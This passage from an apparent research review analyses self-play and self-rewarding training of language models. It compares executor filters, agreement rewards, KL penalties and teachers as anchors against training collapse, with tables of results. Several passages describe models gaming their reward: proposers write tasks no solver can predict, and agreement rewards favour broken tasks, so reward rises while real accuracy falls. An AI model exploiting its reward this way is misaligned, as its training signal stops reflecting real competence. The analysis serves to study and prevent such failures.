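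The executor is used here both to filter training tasks and to determine which answers earn a reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these roles in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what short Python programs print, using programs the model wrote itself. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and printed the same output on two runs.

The solver's reward was based either on whether its answer matched the program's real output or on the share of its 16 responses that gave the same answer. The proposer received more reward for tasks the solver got wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had stated.

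Pu and colleagues repeated all their experiments in a tiny language of 15 arithmetic and logical operations, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. The starting model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 71% | 61% |
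| On | real output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | claimed output | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | claimed output | real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | claimed output | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The third row is the most surprising. Neither role ever received a reward based on a real output, and the executor only rejected programs that failed or behaved inconsistently. Python accuracy still rose by 53 points, compared with 57 when real outputs set both rewards. (The gains on the tiny language are less certain, because each score comes from 150 questions and has a standard error of about four points.)

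Without the filter, even rewards based on real outputs failed on Python. The proposer began to write programs whose outputs no solver could learn to predict, because they depended on random ordering or on how the computer displays decimals. In the tiny language, where such programs can't exist, the same rewards left accuracy near its starting level. The agreement reward failed in both settings. Agreement is easy to reach on a broken task, so broken tasks earned more reward than good ones and training favored them.

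When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, the model collapsed faster if the proposer had access to real outputs than if it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver could learn to agree with itself more quickly.

The paper concludes that a strict filter is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. Its own results from the tiny language limit the second claim, and the collapse of majority voting on DAPO casts doubt on the first. DAPO consists of real competition problems with definite answers, so its questions should meet the standard of having one stable answer.

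The amount of new material may explain the difference. Late in the filtered Python runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. In the run with real outputs for both roles, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440. The model may have stayed stable partly because it ran out of new tasks, much as it did with the 30 AIME problems. This is an inference, but supplying the third configuration with a steady stream of new, valid programs written by people could test it.

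The filter doesn't have to be perfect, but letting in even a few failed programs does more harm than benchmark scores show. Pu and colleagues admitted a fixed share of the failed programs into the version whose rewards used no real outputs. With 5% admitted, accuracy on Python output prediction fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks grew from 16 to 44 percentage points. With 20% admitted, accuracy on output prediction was 65.1%, and with 40% it was 0.4%. Even at 40%, the average over several tests still looked normal, at 32.9% compared with 31.3% before training.

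Another run kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let in 5%. By step 500, its accuracy was 48.1%, against 68.6% for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, the leak did more harm when it started late than when it was there from the beginning, though this could be chance variation between runs.

Self-play can still fail when its tasks are verifiable. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains on such tasks, reports that training could collapse under any of three proposer rewards unless other stabilizing steps were added. In one illustrative run, the score dropped from 49.9% to 17.3% and recovered only to about 35%. The reward may not reveal the problem. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that rewards could improve steadily while the tasks became unstable or degenerate, and that reward could shift back and forth between proposer and solver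 without either learning anything useful.

One response is to reward the proposer for novelty. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) cites OCNR, a method by Lee, Nam and colleagues that uses "one-class novelty rewards" to counter collapse over repeated rounds of self-play. A one-class model learns to recognize a single set of examples and flags anything unlike them, so such a reward would favor tasks that differ from earlier ones. That addresses repetition, but an unusual task can still be invalid, so the filter would have to stay.

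Recent systems have kept the executor as well. *CompassPlay* (2026) changes how the proposer earns its reward, but the solver's reward still comes from running Python or checking formal proofs in Lean 4. This kind of anchor works only where a program can check the answer, but there it can correct errors the model makes consistently, as long as the model sometimes produces a right answer for training to reinforce.

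### Whether stability is enough

An anchor that holds a model near its starting point can prevent collapse, but it also preserves the errors the model started with.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 5%, so the odds are 12 to 1 against the right answer. A KL penalty alone pulls the policy back toward those odds. With $\beta=0.2$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^5\approx148$ in the best policy. Rewarding answers that match an answer key would shift the odds to about 12 to 1 in favor of the right answer, while rewarding the majority answer would shift them to nearly 1,800 to 1 against it. The penalty is equally strong in both cases and makes both outcomes stable.

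The fixed teacher in *Co-rewarding* showed the same limit. The accuracy of its labels stayed almost flat during training, while the accuracy of the slowly updated teacher's labels rose steadily. The policy trained by the fixed teacher scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500. Storing the original model's votes as permanent pseudo-labels stabilized Self-Rewarded Training but has the same drawback.

The slow teacher's progress also shows that a stable loop can improve on its first answers. Some of the teacher's labels must have changed from wrong to right without any outside information about the answers. This fits the earlier finding that training on some questions can correct the answers to others through shared weights. But the model trained with the best version of *Co-rewarding* still scored five points lower on MATH500 than one trained with reference answers, and it solved about two fewer problems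 on AIME 2024.

Stability is therefore enough to make a model reliably produce answers it can already find, because sharpening has time to work and the model keeps what it had at the start. But when an error appears in most of the model's responses and also affects related questions, nothing in a stable loop favors the right answer over the wrong one.

### Advice, writing and other tasks without a checker

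Most of the remedies above rely on answers that a program can compare. Joarder and colleagues note that their agreement reward needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. For open-ended tasks, they suggest grouping responses by meaning or comparing them against a rubric, but they tested neither.

Even a perfect rule might not help much. Two good letters of condolence can have little in common, while a model's worst clichés may appear in nearly every draft. Rewarding agreement would favor the clichés, and so would rewarding certainty, because stock phrases are easy to predict. The problem is more serious with advice. If a model keeps giving the same mistaken advice about a tenancy dispute, both rewards would favor the mistake.

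A KL penalty and a slow teacher still work without a checker, but they only slow the change. Human ratings could serve as the held-out set for early stopping. Suppose ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 200 rated responses from each of two checkpoints, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.15, so a drop of half a point would be easy to detect. Most developers could afford that many ratings. The raters would need to recognize bad advice, though, and they might share the model's bias toward confident prose.

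A more ambitious approach is to have the model practice grading mathematics and code, where the trainer can compare its verdicts with the truth, and then use the same skill to grade essays or advice. Regular practice could stop the judge from becoming more lenient on checkable work. Whether it would do the same for advice depends on how well the skill transfers, which the trainer can't measure from accuracy on the checkable tasks.

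Self-judging may not work as well on tasks such as giving legal advice as it did on the Countdown puzzle, where checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Judging whether legal advice is sound takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that lacks the knowledge will fail at both. The human rankings used to train the judge in the original self-rewarding experiment were a more direct anchor, but they shaped the judge before the loop began and did not constrain it afterward.

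### Which anchors delay, prevent or correct

The table orders the methods roughly by how much outside information they bring in. "Not shown" means a method stayed stable for as long as the experiments ran, which doesn't prove it always would.

| Method | Outside information about answers | Delays collapse? | Prevents collapse? | Corrects consistent errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward the starting model | None | Slightly | No, at the strengths tested | No |
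| Agreement and certainty with KL-Cov | None | Yes | Not shown | No |
| SIF | None | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Easiest third, chosen by votes | None | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Slow teacher | None | Yes | Not shown | A few, through shared weights |
| Vote on a reworded question | That two wordings share an answer | On MATH, but not reliably on DAPO | No | Only if the error depends on the wording |
| 1% labelled holdout | A few bits | No | Yes, by ending training | No |
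| Filter on self-written tasks | Whether a task has one stable answer | Yes | In the tested runs, but probably not in general | Not directly |
| Executor or answer key as the reward | The correct result | Yes | Usually, if the tasks are valid | Yes, if the model sometimes finds the right answer |
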